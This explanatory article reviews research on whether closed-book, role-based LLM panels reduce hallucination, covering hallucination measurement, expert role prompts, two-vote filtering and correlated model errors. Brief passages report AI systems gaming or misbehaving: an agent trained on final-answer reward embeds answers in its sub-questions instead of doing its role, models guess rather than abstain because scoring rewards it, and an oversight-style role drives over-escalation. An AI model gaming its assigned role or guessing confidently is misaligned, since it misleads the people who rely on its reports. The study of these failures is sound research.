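# Does role-based collaborative reasoning in LLM agents reduce hallucination without retrieval augmentation?

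## Hallucination, role-based panels and retrieval

In role-based collaborative reasoning, several copies of a large language model (LLM) each take a specialist role and work on the same question, and another copy reads their work and gives a single answer. Developers hope that such a panel will catch hallucinations (false or invented statements) that a model working alone would let through.

A panel whose members can't look anything up sometimes reduces hallucination, but not reliably. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared single models with panels and other group arrangements. Hallucination fell for one of the four models and rose in some cases for the other three. A panel can draw out information its models already contain and discard some of their guesses, but a fact that none of them contains has to come from outside.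 Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply such facts by searching a collection of documents and putting the relevant ones in the prompt before the model answers.

### What counts as a hallucination, and how to count it

A hallucination is content a model asserts that is false or unsupported by any available source, but researchers do not share one definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, and four had done so in their own work. If a study of panels counts every reply short of the right answer as a hallucination, its results do not distinguish abstentions, such as "I don't know", from invented answers.

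Hallucinations come in three kinds, and Jang and colleagues give medical examples of each. A factual contradiction is a claim that a reference source refutes, such as the statement that metformin is the first-line drug for type 1 diabetes (it is first-line for type 2). A fabrication is a claim with no basis in established knowledge, such as the statement that a finding appears in roughly 12% of such patients when no reference supports or refutes any such figure. A faithfulness error is a claim that conflicts with the document the model was given or with another claim in the same answer, as when an answer calls a patient's kidney function normal and then adjusts a dose for kidney impairment. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, also distinguishes contradiction from fabrication, and it classifies made-up names, concepts and objects as fabrications.

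Long answers mix true and false statements, so researchers score each statement separately. A grader, usually another language model (an LLM judge), splits the answer into atomic claims. Each claim states one fact and makes sense on its own, with every pronoun replaced by what it refers to. For example, an invented answer about a new patient might read, "She has type 2 diabetes and normal kidney function, so she should start metformin, the first-line drug. About 12% of patients stop it within a month." A grader might extract five claims: the diagnosis, the kidney function, the recommendation to start metformin, metformin's first-line status, and the 12% figure.

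The judge then compares each claim with reference material. In Jang and colleagues' procedure for exam questions, it first checks claims against the exam material, which consists of the case, the answer options and a human-written explanation. It then checks any unsettled claims against a collection of 346,691 medical passages. A claim counts as a contradiction if either the exam material or the passages refute it, and as a fabrication if neither can settle it. If the 12% is the only failed claim in the example, the answer's share of hallucinated claims is one in five, or 20%.

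The hallucination rate is the average of these shares. If answer *i* contains *n*ᵢ atomic claims, of which *h*ᵢ are false or unsupported, then over *N* answers the rate is

*H* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*h*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ)

A second answer with one error in ten claims has an error share of 10%, and averaging the two answers' shares gives a rate of 15%. Pooling all fifteen claims would give about 13%, because the longer answer would count for more.

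The fabrication part of the rate depends heavily on the reference library. In a pilot on 336 claims that the written explanations did not settle, Jang and colleagues could settle 68% with their own collection but only 42% with the benchmark's passages. With the weaker library, more claims in the same answers would have been counted as fabricated, so a measured fabrication rate is an upper bound on how much was invented. The labels are also hard for people to apply. Two human annotators choosing between supported, contradicted and not stated agreed on 64% of 150 claims.

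### One question, two systems

Jang and colleagues publish the prompts for their panel, so a reader can follow a question through it. Suppose a user asks which drug the diabetic patient should start. Three specialists receive the question at the same time, each with a role prompt, which is an instruction to act as a particular expert. The diagnostician focuses on the clinical presentation, and the pharmacist on drug names, doses and interactions. The third, a general fact-checker, is instructed to verify claims against established medical knowledge. All three run on the same underlying LLM, called the backbone model, and none sees what the others write.

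The moderator then receives the original question and the three opinions. It is told to write one final answer using only conclusions that at least two specialists support. It would drop the 12% figure if only the pharmacist mentions it, but keep it if the diagnostician happens to produce the same figure. It would also drop a correct warning that only the pharmacist gave. In a debate, the other common arrangement, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds before an aggregator, which takes the moderator's place, writes the final answer.

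The user supplied the question, and the designers supplied four instructions about what to attend to and what to keep. The backbone model generated everything else. The fact-checker's instructions mention established medical knowledge, but the fact-checker can't look anything up and relies on the same training that produced the pharmacist's claim.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) divides the RAG process into stages before, during and after retrieval. The system may first rewrite the question as a better search query. A retriever then searches an external collection by matching keywords, comparing numerical representations of meaning, or both, and the system may re-rank the results and cut irrelevant passages. Most systems add the remaining passages to the prompt alongside the question, and the model then answers. Retrieval can therefore give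 the model facts it did not learn in training, such as those in a guideline passage on metformin.

Retrieval helps only if the search finds a useful passage and the model uses it. It can also introduce faithfulness errors, where the answer conflicts with the passage. A designer can give a panel a search tool, but a drop in hallucination could then come from the search rather than the deliberation. A test of deliberation therefore has to be closed-book, without search, documents or other tools.

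### Missing facts and unused facts

How much the lack of outside information hurts depends on why the model was wrong. It may lack the fact, or it may answer wrongly even though it can produce the fact on other occasions.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) built a test in *HACK* to separate these causes. They asked three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, factual questions and took six closed-book answers to each, one with the model's most probable wording and five with some randomness. They counted a model as holding a fact if all six answers were right and as lacking it if all six were wrong. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the models held about two-thirds of the facts and lacked about 30%. On Natural Questions, which comes from real search queries, they held about a third and lacked over 60%.

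The researchers then asked about the held facts again with changed prompts. Some asked for accuracy, some imitated a hesitant user, and one described a student who only needed to pass. The models now got 4% to 6% of the held TriviaQA facts wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. Llama, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox under a prompt that asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. To check the sorting, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which shifts a model's internal activations toward the pattern typical of correct answers without adding facts. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on held facts and only 5% to 7% of the errors on missing ones.

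The six-out-of-six standard is strict, which makes unused knowledge look rare. Llama's errors on facts it held make up roughly 3% of all TriviaQA questions, compared with 31% that it never answered correctly. Kim and colleagues used a looser standard and found nearly the opposite. They reworded each question, varied the instructions and sampling settings, and counted a fact as accessible if any version produced the right answer. With ten rewordings, 62% of two small models' errors concerned accessible facts, and 36% stayed confidently wrong in every version.

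Much of the disagreement is about when a model counts as holding a fact, because holding one is a matter of degree. In Kim and colleagues' data, one model got the median accessible fact right on only 17% of rewordings, and the other on 13%. If three specialists each had an independent 15% chance of giving the right answer, at least one would give it 39% of the time, but two or more would do so only 6% of the time. A moderator that required two votes would therefore usually discard a fact that one specialist had recovered. Recovering the fact would then depend on an agent recognising the right answer when it read it.

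Some evidence suggests that models recognize facts more easily than they recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could complete it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them with the direction reversed. For example, a model may name the club where a band first played but fail to name the band that started at that club. For nearly every model, reversed questions were harder than direct ones when it had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could pick from a list. An agent reading another agent's draft is somewhat like a model picking from a list, which is the best argument for deliberation.

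In the same study, the larger models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them directly. When models designed for step-by-step reasoning reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed, but at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded. So a single model that reasons for longer already gets much of the benefit that might be attributed to a panel. Wikipedia is a staple of training data, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to how well models encode rare drug interactions.

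Models also make errors by not using what they know when a question needs two facts at once. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether a model could choose between two candidates, and used separate questions to test whether it knew the fact that ruled one out and the fact that fitted the other. When one version of Claude chose wrongly, it had answered both separate questions correctly about 61% of the time. Ignorance of both facts explained at most 5.5% of errors.

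### Why a model guesses

A model that lacks a fact could still avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure to do this to how models are trained and scored.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare the task of writing valid statements with the task of sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones, and prove that

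err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_sort is its error rate when its own probabilities are used to sort valid statements from erroneous ones. The ratio |V|/|E| compares the number of valid statements with the number of erroneous ones; it is tiny for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. Sorting is easy for spelling, which follows patterns, so errors are few. Because birthdays follow no pattern, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, even when the text contains no mistakes. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would avoid these errors, but its probabilities would fit the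 training text badly.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the way most tests are scored discourages this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two models with similar accuracy but very different error rates. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%.

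Putting a model on a panel does not change its incentive to guess, whereas scoring rules that penalise wrong answers would. The moderator in the clinical panel is instructed to give a single final answer and is not given the option to decline. RAG does not remove the incentive either, since the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

A single line in the prompt can suppress many guesses. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors that stayed confidently wrong under every rewording fell from 36% to 4%, and most of these became expressions of uncertainty. Errors on accessible facts barely changed, from 62% to 64%. Any reduction in guessing credited to a panel should therefore be compared with the effect of this instruction.

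### What deliberation could change

In a closed-book panel, then, deliberation might recover a fact that some agent holds but failed to use, or suppress guesses that other agents do not share. It cannot supply a fact that no agent holds, as Jang and colleagues point out.

The prediction allows for agents that infer a conclusion from facts they do hold, or reach it by luck. It also depends on which models are on the panel. Simhi and colleagues found that two different models rarely make errors on the same facts when both hold them. The overlap between their errors was 0.09 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A panel that mixes backbone models could therefore recover more of these facts than one built from copies of a single model.

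Recovery and suppression should be distinguishable in the data, because recovery replaces wrong claims with right ones, while suppression removes claims or replaces them with admissions of ignorance. With suppression, the user learns nothing new about the patient. If no agent has the fact, only retrieval should regularly produce a right answer, and even then not always. Of the methods Kim and colleagues tested, only those that bring in external knowledge corrected the persistent errors at a rate well above zero, about 20%.

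## What a specialist role prompt changes in a model's answer

The specialists in Jang and colleagues' clinical panel share a backbone model, so their drafts differ only because of chance and their role prompts. Researchers test what a role prompt does by giving one model the same questions with and without it.

Expertise roles name a profession or field, as in "You are a cardiologist", and designers use them hoping to get the answer a cardiologist would give. Functional roles name a job within the group, such as planner or critic, and specify what that agent should and should not produce. The pharmacist in the clinical panel has an expertise role, while the fact-checker's role is mostly functional.

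### Expertise roles on factual questions

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave six open models twelve roles. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician and a humanities scholar, and four were defined by behavior, such as a critic and a safety monitor. Each role came in three lengths, from a label of about five tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "You are a mathematician", to a description of about 150 tokens covering the expert's training, habits and standards. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the label and 66.3% with the long description.

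Those percentages match the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and are too high to be an average of all six. Hu and colleagues also report MMLU accuracy for five models separately, and the loss varies enormously:

| Model | No role | Role matched to the subject | Average over all twelve roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
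| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The twelve roles include a storyteller and a software engineer, yet their average score is within three points of the matched role's for every model. Most of the loss seems to come from adding any role text, regardless of which expert it names.

Llama's drop in accuracy on social science questions, from 77.3% to 21.8%, looks more like a measurement fault than lost knowledge. The lower score is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The role in that case was only a "helpful assistant", because none of the eight experts covered social science. Hu and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer, instead of letting it write one out. A model that favoured one letter regardless of the question would score about 25%, so the role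 may have changed the choice of letter without changing what the model would have written in a sentence.

Long versions of the same expert roles raised some scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part tasks that another LLM scores from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information, 0.60 for science and engineering and 0.40 for reasoning, but fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. Each category has only ten tasks, so the smaller changes are weak evidence of a real effect. Much of the gain was in format and tone. For example, a writer's role turned a two-sentence request for feedback into an email with a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list, and the score rose from 7 to 9. The long safety monitor role raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

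The other large experiment was more favourable to expert roles. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The role was a single sentence, and the models wrote out their answers. Depending on the model and type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks.

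Roles written for each question gave the best results. A separate model generated a broad, a focused and a niche expert for each question, for instance in history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation. Focused and niche experts produced significant gains on average, while broad experts and experts chosen once for a whole task did not. With focused experts, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. But with niche experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

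When a model reads the question before writing a role, the role can include a hint about the topic, such as "You are an expert in Minoan civilisation". In this case, a 27-billion-parameter model gave the hint to one with 3 billion parameters. Some roles also contained instructions. In one set of tasks, the model had to answer from a passage that conflicted with what it had learned in training, and a sample niche-expert role described an expert skilled at using the passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge".

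The expertise named in the prompt had little effect. Across all the models and tasks, each step closer to the right field, from unrelated to related to exact match, added 0.2 percentage points, and each step from broad to niche expertise added 0.8. On many tasks, prompts naming an expert in the wrong field did about as well as those naming an expert in the right one.

Irrelevant details in the prompt sometimes had a large effect. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, and accuracy dropped by almost 30 points in the worst case. They scored each task by its worst name or colour, so the typical drop is much smaller. But the effect was common. With Llama-3.1-70B, the colours made a significant difference on 59% of tasks. Larger models were no more robust than small ones by default. Explicitly telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes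 made the two largest more robust but didn't help the rest. Naming a pharmacist agent to make a transcript easier to read may therefore change the answers.

### What might reconcile the two experiments

The choice of models can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The length of the roles explains a little of it, because Hu and colleagues' long roles lowered MMLU scores more than their short ones, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues used only short ones. But even a five-token label lowered Qwen's score by more than three points.

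Counting significant differences could also miss small losses. Most of the 27 tasks have between 400 and 1,300 questions, and a true loss of two or three points on a task that size would often not be statistically significant. But if such losses were widespread, pooling the tasks should reveal them, and the pooled effect of a plain expert role was slightly positive.

That leaves the scoring method as the most likely reason. The probability a model gives to an answer letter is easily disturbed by changes to the text before it, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning has a chance to recover. If so, the MMLU losses are weak evidence about panels, whose members write in full. Scoring can't fully explain the losses, though, because Mistral-7B's written answers on MT-Bench also got worse with matched experts, falling from an average of 8.74 to 7.16. No one has yet run the same roles and questions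 under both scoring methods, which would settle the matter with little effort.

Both experiments counted wrong answers to questions with a known solution, which does not measure hallucination directly. Most of those questions did not call for the extra claims that make up a long answer about a patient.

### Longer answers that sound more expert

Answering open-ended questions is closer to what a panel does. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, with no indication of which prompt had produced it.

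When the system picked a fitting role for each question, judged depth of expertise rose from 3.638 to 3.923 and clarity fell from 4.896 to 4.550. Accuracy changed little, from 4.054 to 4.005. A simpler prompt that named an expert in the field had smaller effects, with depth at 3.823, clarity at 4.716 and accuracy at 4.052. Answers with a selected role were also substantially longer, with more caveats, more specialist terms and more structured recommendations.

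The judge gave one mark to the whole answer and did not count claims, so a longer answer could contain more false claims even if its accuracy score did not change. If the hallucination rate stayed at 5% of claims, an answer with 20 claims would contain one false claim on average, and an answer with 30 would contain 1.5.

The role did help with some kinds of question. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, answers with the selected role scored slightly higher overall than answers without a role (4.403 against 4.376). On requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation, they scored lower (4.319 against 4.435). Xiao and colleagues suggest that caution and structure are more useful to someone seeking advice. All of these results come from one small answering model and one LLM judge, and judges may prefer text that sounds expert.

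### A role can shift a decision without improving it

In clinical triage, a role prompt can seem to add expertise when it has only shifted the model's decision threshold. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The cases were 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 people with everyday complaints. The prompts differed only in one sentence that gave the model a role, such as emergency physician or emergency nurse.

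The medical roles raised accuracy on the emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the routine cases by about 10. They also made the models more likely to call a case urgent, by as much as 21 points for one model. A model that sent everyone to the emergency department would do very well on suspected strokes and badly on sore throats, without being any better at telling them apart. The results fit that pattern, although they don't rule out some real improvement on the emergencies.

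Adding an adjective to the role did not give reliable control either. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B labeled 72% of cases urgent when prompted as a cautious physician and 69% when prompted as a bold one. MedGemma-27B showed the opposite pattern, with 85% for the cautious physician and 87% for the bold one. A designer can't assume that a model prompted as a "careful" pharmacist will make fewer unsupported claims than one prompted as an ordinary pharmacist.

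Panels show a similar pull towards the concern a role names. *DiscernBench* (2026), which tests the judgement of agents in institutional settings, includes a panel with an "Oversight Specialist". When the researchers removed that agent, over-escalation fell from 41.9% to 22.7% with Phi-4, from 23.7% to 20.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 7.5% to 0.6% with Llama-3.1-8B. The overall score stayed fairly stable. Removing the agent also removed its messages, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the role's wording.

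### What happens when the functional roles are deleted

Isolating the effect of role wording requires keeping the agents and removing only their roles. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) did this with a common three-agent team. The Planner breaks a problem into steps and must not compute or answer, the Executor carries out the plan, and the Reviewer criticises the result and decides whether to submit it. One model plays all three. In the comparison team, all three agents received the same prompt, which said they were solving the problem together. The turn order, call budget and external evaluator did not change.

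The roles divided the work. Yang and colleagues counted how often all three agents gave a final answer in the first round, which means that none of them was specialising. This happened in at most 12% of first rounds with roles and at least 85% without them. Most of the change came from the Planner, which almost never answered when told not to and nearly always answered without that instruction. The role-free prompt also asked every agent for its current best answer, so the change partly reflects that request.

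Dividing the work did not improve the first answer the team submitted. On competition mathematics, Gemma 4 got 80.2% right with or without roles, Llama-3.3-70B got 30.8% with them and 31.6% without, and gpt-oss-120b got 71.3% with them and 76.3% without. Yang and colleagues suggest that three full attempts gave gpt-oss-120b more chances to find the solution than one plan and one attempt, but they did not test this.

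Teams without roles recovered from a wrong first answer more often than teams with roles, both for every model and on a second set of problems from college science. In mathematics, Gemma 4's team eventually corrected 60.9% of its failures without roles and 22.2% with them. This was mostly because the Reviewer often refused to submit, so the team got less feedback from an evaluator that knew the right answer and returned a verdict and a hint after each submission. On problems where the first answer was wrong, the team with roles submitted 1.27 times on average and the team without them 3.20 times. When the researchers kept the role prompts but forced a submission in every round, recovery on a subset of 400 problems rose from 19.8% to 61.3%.

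A closed-book panel has no evaluator that knows the answer, so the recovery figures don't carry over to it directly. Yang and colleagues came closer to that setting in a side experiment that hid the verdicts and hints from role-free teams of three agents running the same model. The Gemma 4 team stuck to a single answer in 84.5% of its failed runs and corrected only 5.1% of them, while the gpt-oss team changed its answer more freely and corrected 24.7%. The teams still had help that a real panel lacks, because the evaluator stopped the run as soon as an answer was right.

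The tasks were also mathematics and science problems, not recall of facts. An agent can check a sum by redoing it, but it can't work out what share of patients stop taking metformin by reasoning alone. Planning may help even less with recall, because a question about a single fact can't be broken into many steps.

Removing an agent takes away its work as well as its role text, so it doesn't measure the effect of the role text alone. Results from such tests are still sometimes cited in favour of specialist roles. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), removing a whole agent lowered the success rate in 91% of the cases tested, and the losses were especially large when a programming team lost the agent that wrote the code.

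The wrong role can also do more harm than no role. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), a team built for one subject received the roles of a team built for another. On most datasets, this hurt performance more than giving it the other team's pattern of connections. The emergency physician who did badly on routine complaints is a similar case. A panel with fixed specialists will get many questions outside their fields.

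### Other ways to get errors noticed

Giving a model a critic's job title can make it challenge a claim, and so can changing where the claim appears in the conversation. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted an error such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then presented the same text as a user message, tool output or a memory entry. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly raised the share of errors that the model explicitly rejected, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the planted arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but flagged 86.7% of them when they were presented as memory entries.

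The final answers did not improve, because the models had often worked out the right value without saying so and left the wrong one uncorrected. This suggests that a reviewer on a panel may flag more errors because it receives the draft as someone else's message. Any model in that position would have the advantage, even if it isn't called a critic. Explicit flags are still useful in a long answer, where a false statement can remain alongside a correct conclusion.

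Assigning a role also does not guarantee that an agent will perform it. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained a two-agent system and rewarded it only for correct final answers. One agent was supposed to split a question into smaller ones for a weaker agent to solve. During training, the share of its sub-questions that already contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%. Accuracy also rose, but 86% of the gain disappeared when the researchers held the agent to its role. In a retrieval system trained the same way, the agent that was supposed to answer from a retrieved passage came to rely on its memory. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that agents are performing their assigned roles.

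### Why a role cannot add knowledge

Cao and colleagues also give a precise way to describe what a role prompt does. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. For a token *v* after the text *h*, they define the effect of the role as

*u*(*h*, *v*) = log *p*(*v* | *h*, role prompt) − log *p*(*v* | *h*, neutral prompt)

Equivalently, a continuation's probability with the role is its probability without the role multiplied by e^*u*. The role makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, which hold what the model learned in training.

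If a role makes the right drug name ten times as likely (*u* is about 2.3), a model that would have given the name 5% of the time now gives it half the time. A model that does not know the name, and would have given it once in 10,000 attempts, now gives it once in 1,000. A role can therefore help a model use a fact that it already partly recalls, much as rewording the question did in Kim and colleagues' tests. It can also make the model fail to recall such a fact.

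The formula alone doesn't prove that roles add no knowledge, because it describes any change to a prompt, including adding a retrieved passage. But unlike a retrieved passage, which can contain the right drug name, "You are a pharmacist" contains no drug names.

A specialist role can still help a panel of agents by directing attention to drug interactions that a general answer would skip, stopping two agents from doing the same work, or setting a suitable tone. But if the model never learned how many patients stop taking metformin in the first month, prompting it to act as a pharmacist may make it more likely to give a figure without making that figure more likely to be right.

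## Independent drafts and agreement as a filter

Jang and colleagues' panel also uses a two-vote rule to filter out guesses. If the pharmacist agent guesses how many patients stop taking metformin, the guess should reach the user only if a second agent, writing separately, makes the same one. The rule gives less protection the more often agents make the same mistake.

### The two-of-three rule

Suppose each of three agents asserts a particular false claim with probability *p*, independently of the others. There are three ways for exactly two of them to assert it, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three assert it with probability *p*³. The claim therefore survives with probability

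*S* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* = 0.3, this is 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216, so the rule removes a little over a quarter of the false claims. With *p* = 0.7, which is above the break-even point of 0.5, it is 0.784, and the panel is more likely than a single agent to assert the falsehood.

Agents that learned from similar text are unlikely to err independently. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that in a share *c* of cases the three agents behave as one, and either all assert the falsehood or all leave it out. The survival rate is then

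*cp* + (1 − *c*)*S*

With *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.6, this comes to 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.216 = 0.266, so the rule now removes only about one false claim in nine.

| Chance that one agent makes the claim | Chance that it survives, independent agents | Chance that it survives, *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 26.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 73.4% |
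| 90% | 97.2% | 92.9% |

The formula is the same whether a claim is true or false, so the table also applies to true claims. If the agents are independent, a fact that each recalls 90% of the time passes the filter 97% of the time. But the rule discards most facts that only one agent recalls, and the user can't tell that any agent raised them.

Three copies of one model write independently on any single question, because no copy's random choices affect another's. But the chance of error, *p*, varies from question to question. If a model asserts a falsehood every time on 30% of questions and never on the rest, its average error rate is 0.3, and voting removes none of these errors, however many copies are used.

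### Scattered inventions and shared misconceptions

Checking for agreement between independent agents easily filters out made-up citations because there are many possible titles to invent, so two agents rarely invent the same one. Suppose an agent invents a reference 30% of the time and picks it from 100 equally plausible titles. The probability that it invents any particular title is then 0.003, and the chance that at least two of three independent agents invent the same one is about 0.3%. If there were only one title to invent, that chance would be 21.6%.

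Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references in four fields and checked 69,557 citations against three scholarly databases. About 58% of the citations matched a real work. Of the works that at least three models cited, 95.6% were real, and of the works that appeared in at least two of three runs of the same prompt, 88.9% were real. Repetition is therefore a good sign that a reference exists, even without a second model. But a filter based on agreement would probably tend to lose obscure papers, since the real works that the models cited had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model.

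Common misconceptions are much harder to filter. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in different formats, such as with the options reordered. On Med-HALT, a medical test, the models' answers to more than half of the questions changed with the format, even though overall accuracy barely moved. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, several models changed their answers to only about a fifth of the questions, and many of the wrong answers stayed the same.

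One Med-HALT question described a pregnant woman with a fever and joint pain whose doctors were testing for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed. Llama3-8B-Instruct repeatedly chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, over amoxicillin. A vote might correct Llama3-8B's answer, but three copies of Llama3-8B-Instruct would probably agree on tetracycline.

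### The same filter without roles

A designer can filter by agreement without using specialists. Self-consistency samples one model several times with the same prompt and takes the most common answer. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which compares voting with debate, reports that the original version of the method gained 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Self-consistency is therefore the natural baseline for a panel of specialists. Three specialists may outperform one agent simply because they make three attempts, in which case their roles did not cause the improvement.

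Agreement can also tell a system when to abstain. One measure, semantic entropy, sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates

*SE* = −Σ *P*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ

where *P*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. It is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out, so a system can decline to answer above some threshold. But a model that recommends tetracycline every time also has an entropy of zero. Ganesh and colleagues found that detection methods of this general kind mostly pick up inconsistency, whether or not the answer is wrong.

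### How often models make the same mistake

Giving each agent a different backbone model should help if models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

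Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Random picking is a weak baseline, because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, so the 60% figure would greatly overstate how often two models invent the same citation. The figure is better evidence about errors where one wrong answer stands out, such as repeating a popular misconception or confusing two similar drugs.

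Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A value of zero means that the models agree no more than independent models would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. Upgrading a panel's backbones should therefore lower *p*, but may raise *c*.

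*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. Across these questions, the share of models choosing the most common wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what random choice would produce, to 100%.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, repeated the exercise with 67 newer models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Voting can't solve those problems because it can only return an answer that some model gave. Correlations between pairs of models would have predicted a rate of only 2.3%, so relying on them can make a large panel look safer than it is. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, every model in the pool failed on the same 12.7%. But the models may give different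 wrong answers, so a rule that requires agreement could still discard many of those errors.

### Different roles or different backbones

Few studies seem to have directly measured whether role prompts make errors more independent. The closest substitute is evidence on rewording, since a role prompt also changes the text before the question. Changing the format altered so many answers on Med-HALT that three role prompts would probably make some errors there differ between roles too. But assigning roles to a single backbone is unlikely to change many of the errors that survived every rewording in Kim, Gal and colleagues' tests.

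A role can also change how agents talk more than what they conclude. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave groups of models opinion questions and told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, friendly models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of their replies, and hostile models in 10% to 19%. Yet the models ended with their initial answer in over 90% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no right answer, so this is only indirect evidence about how a critic would treat a false claim.

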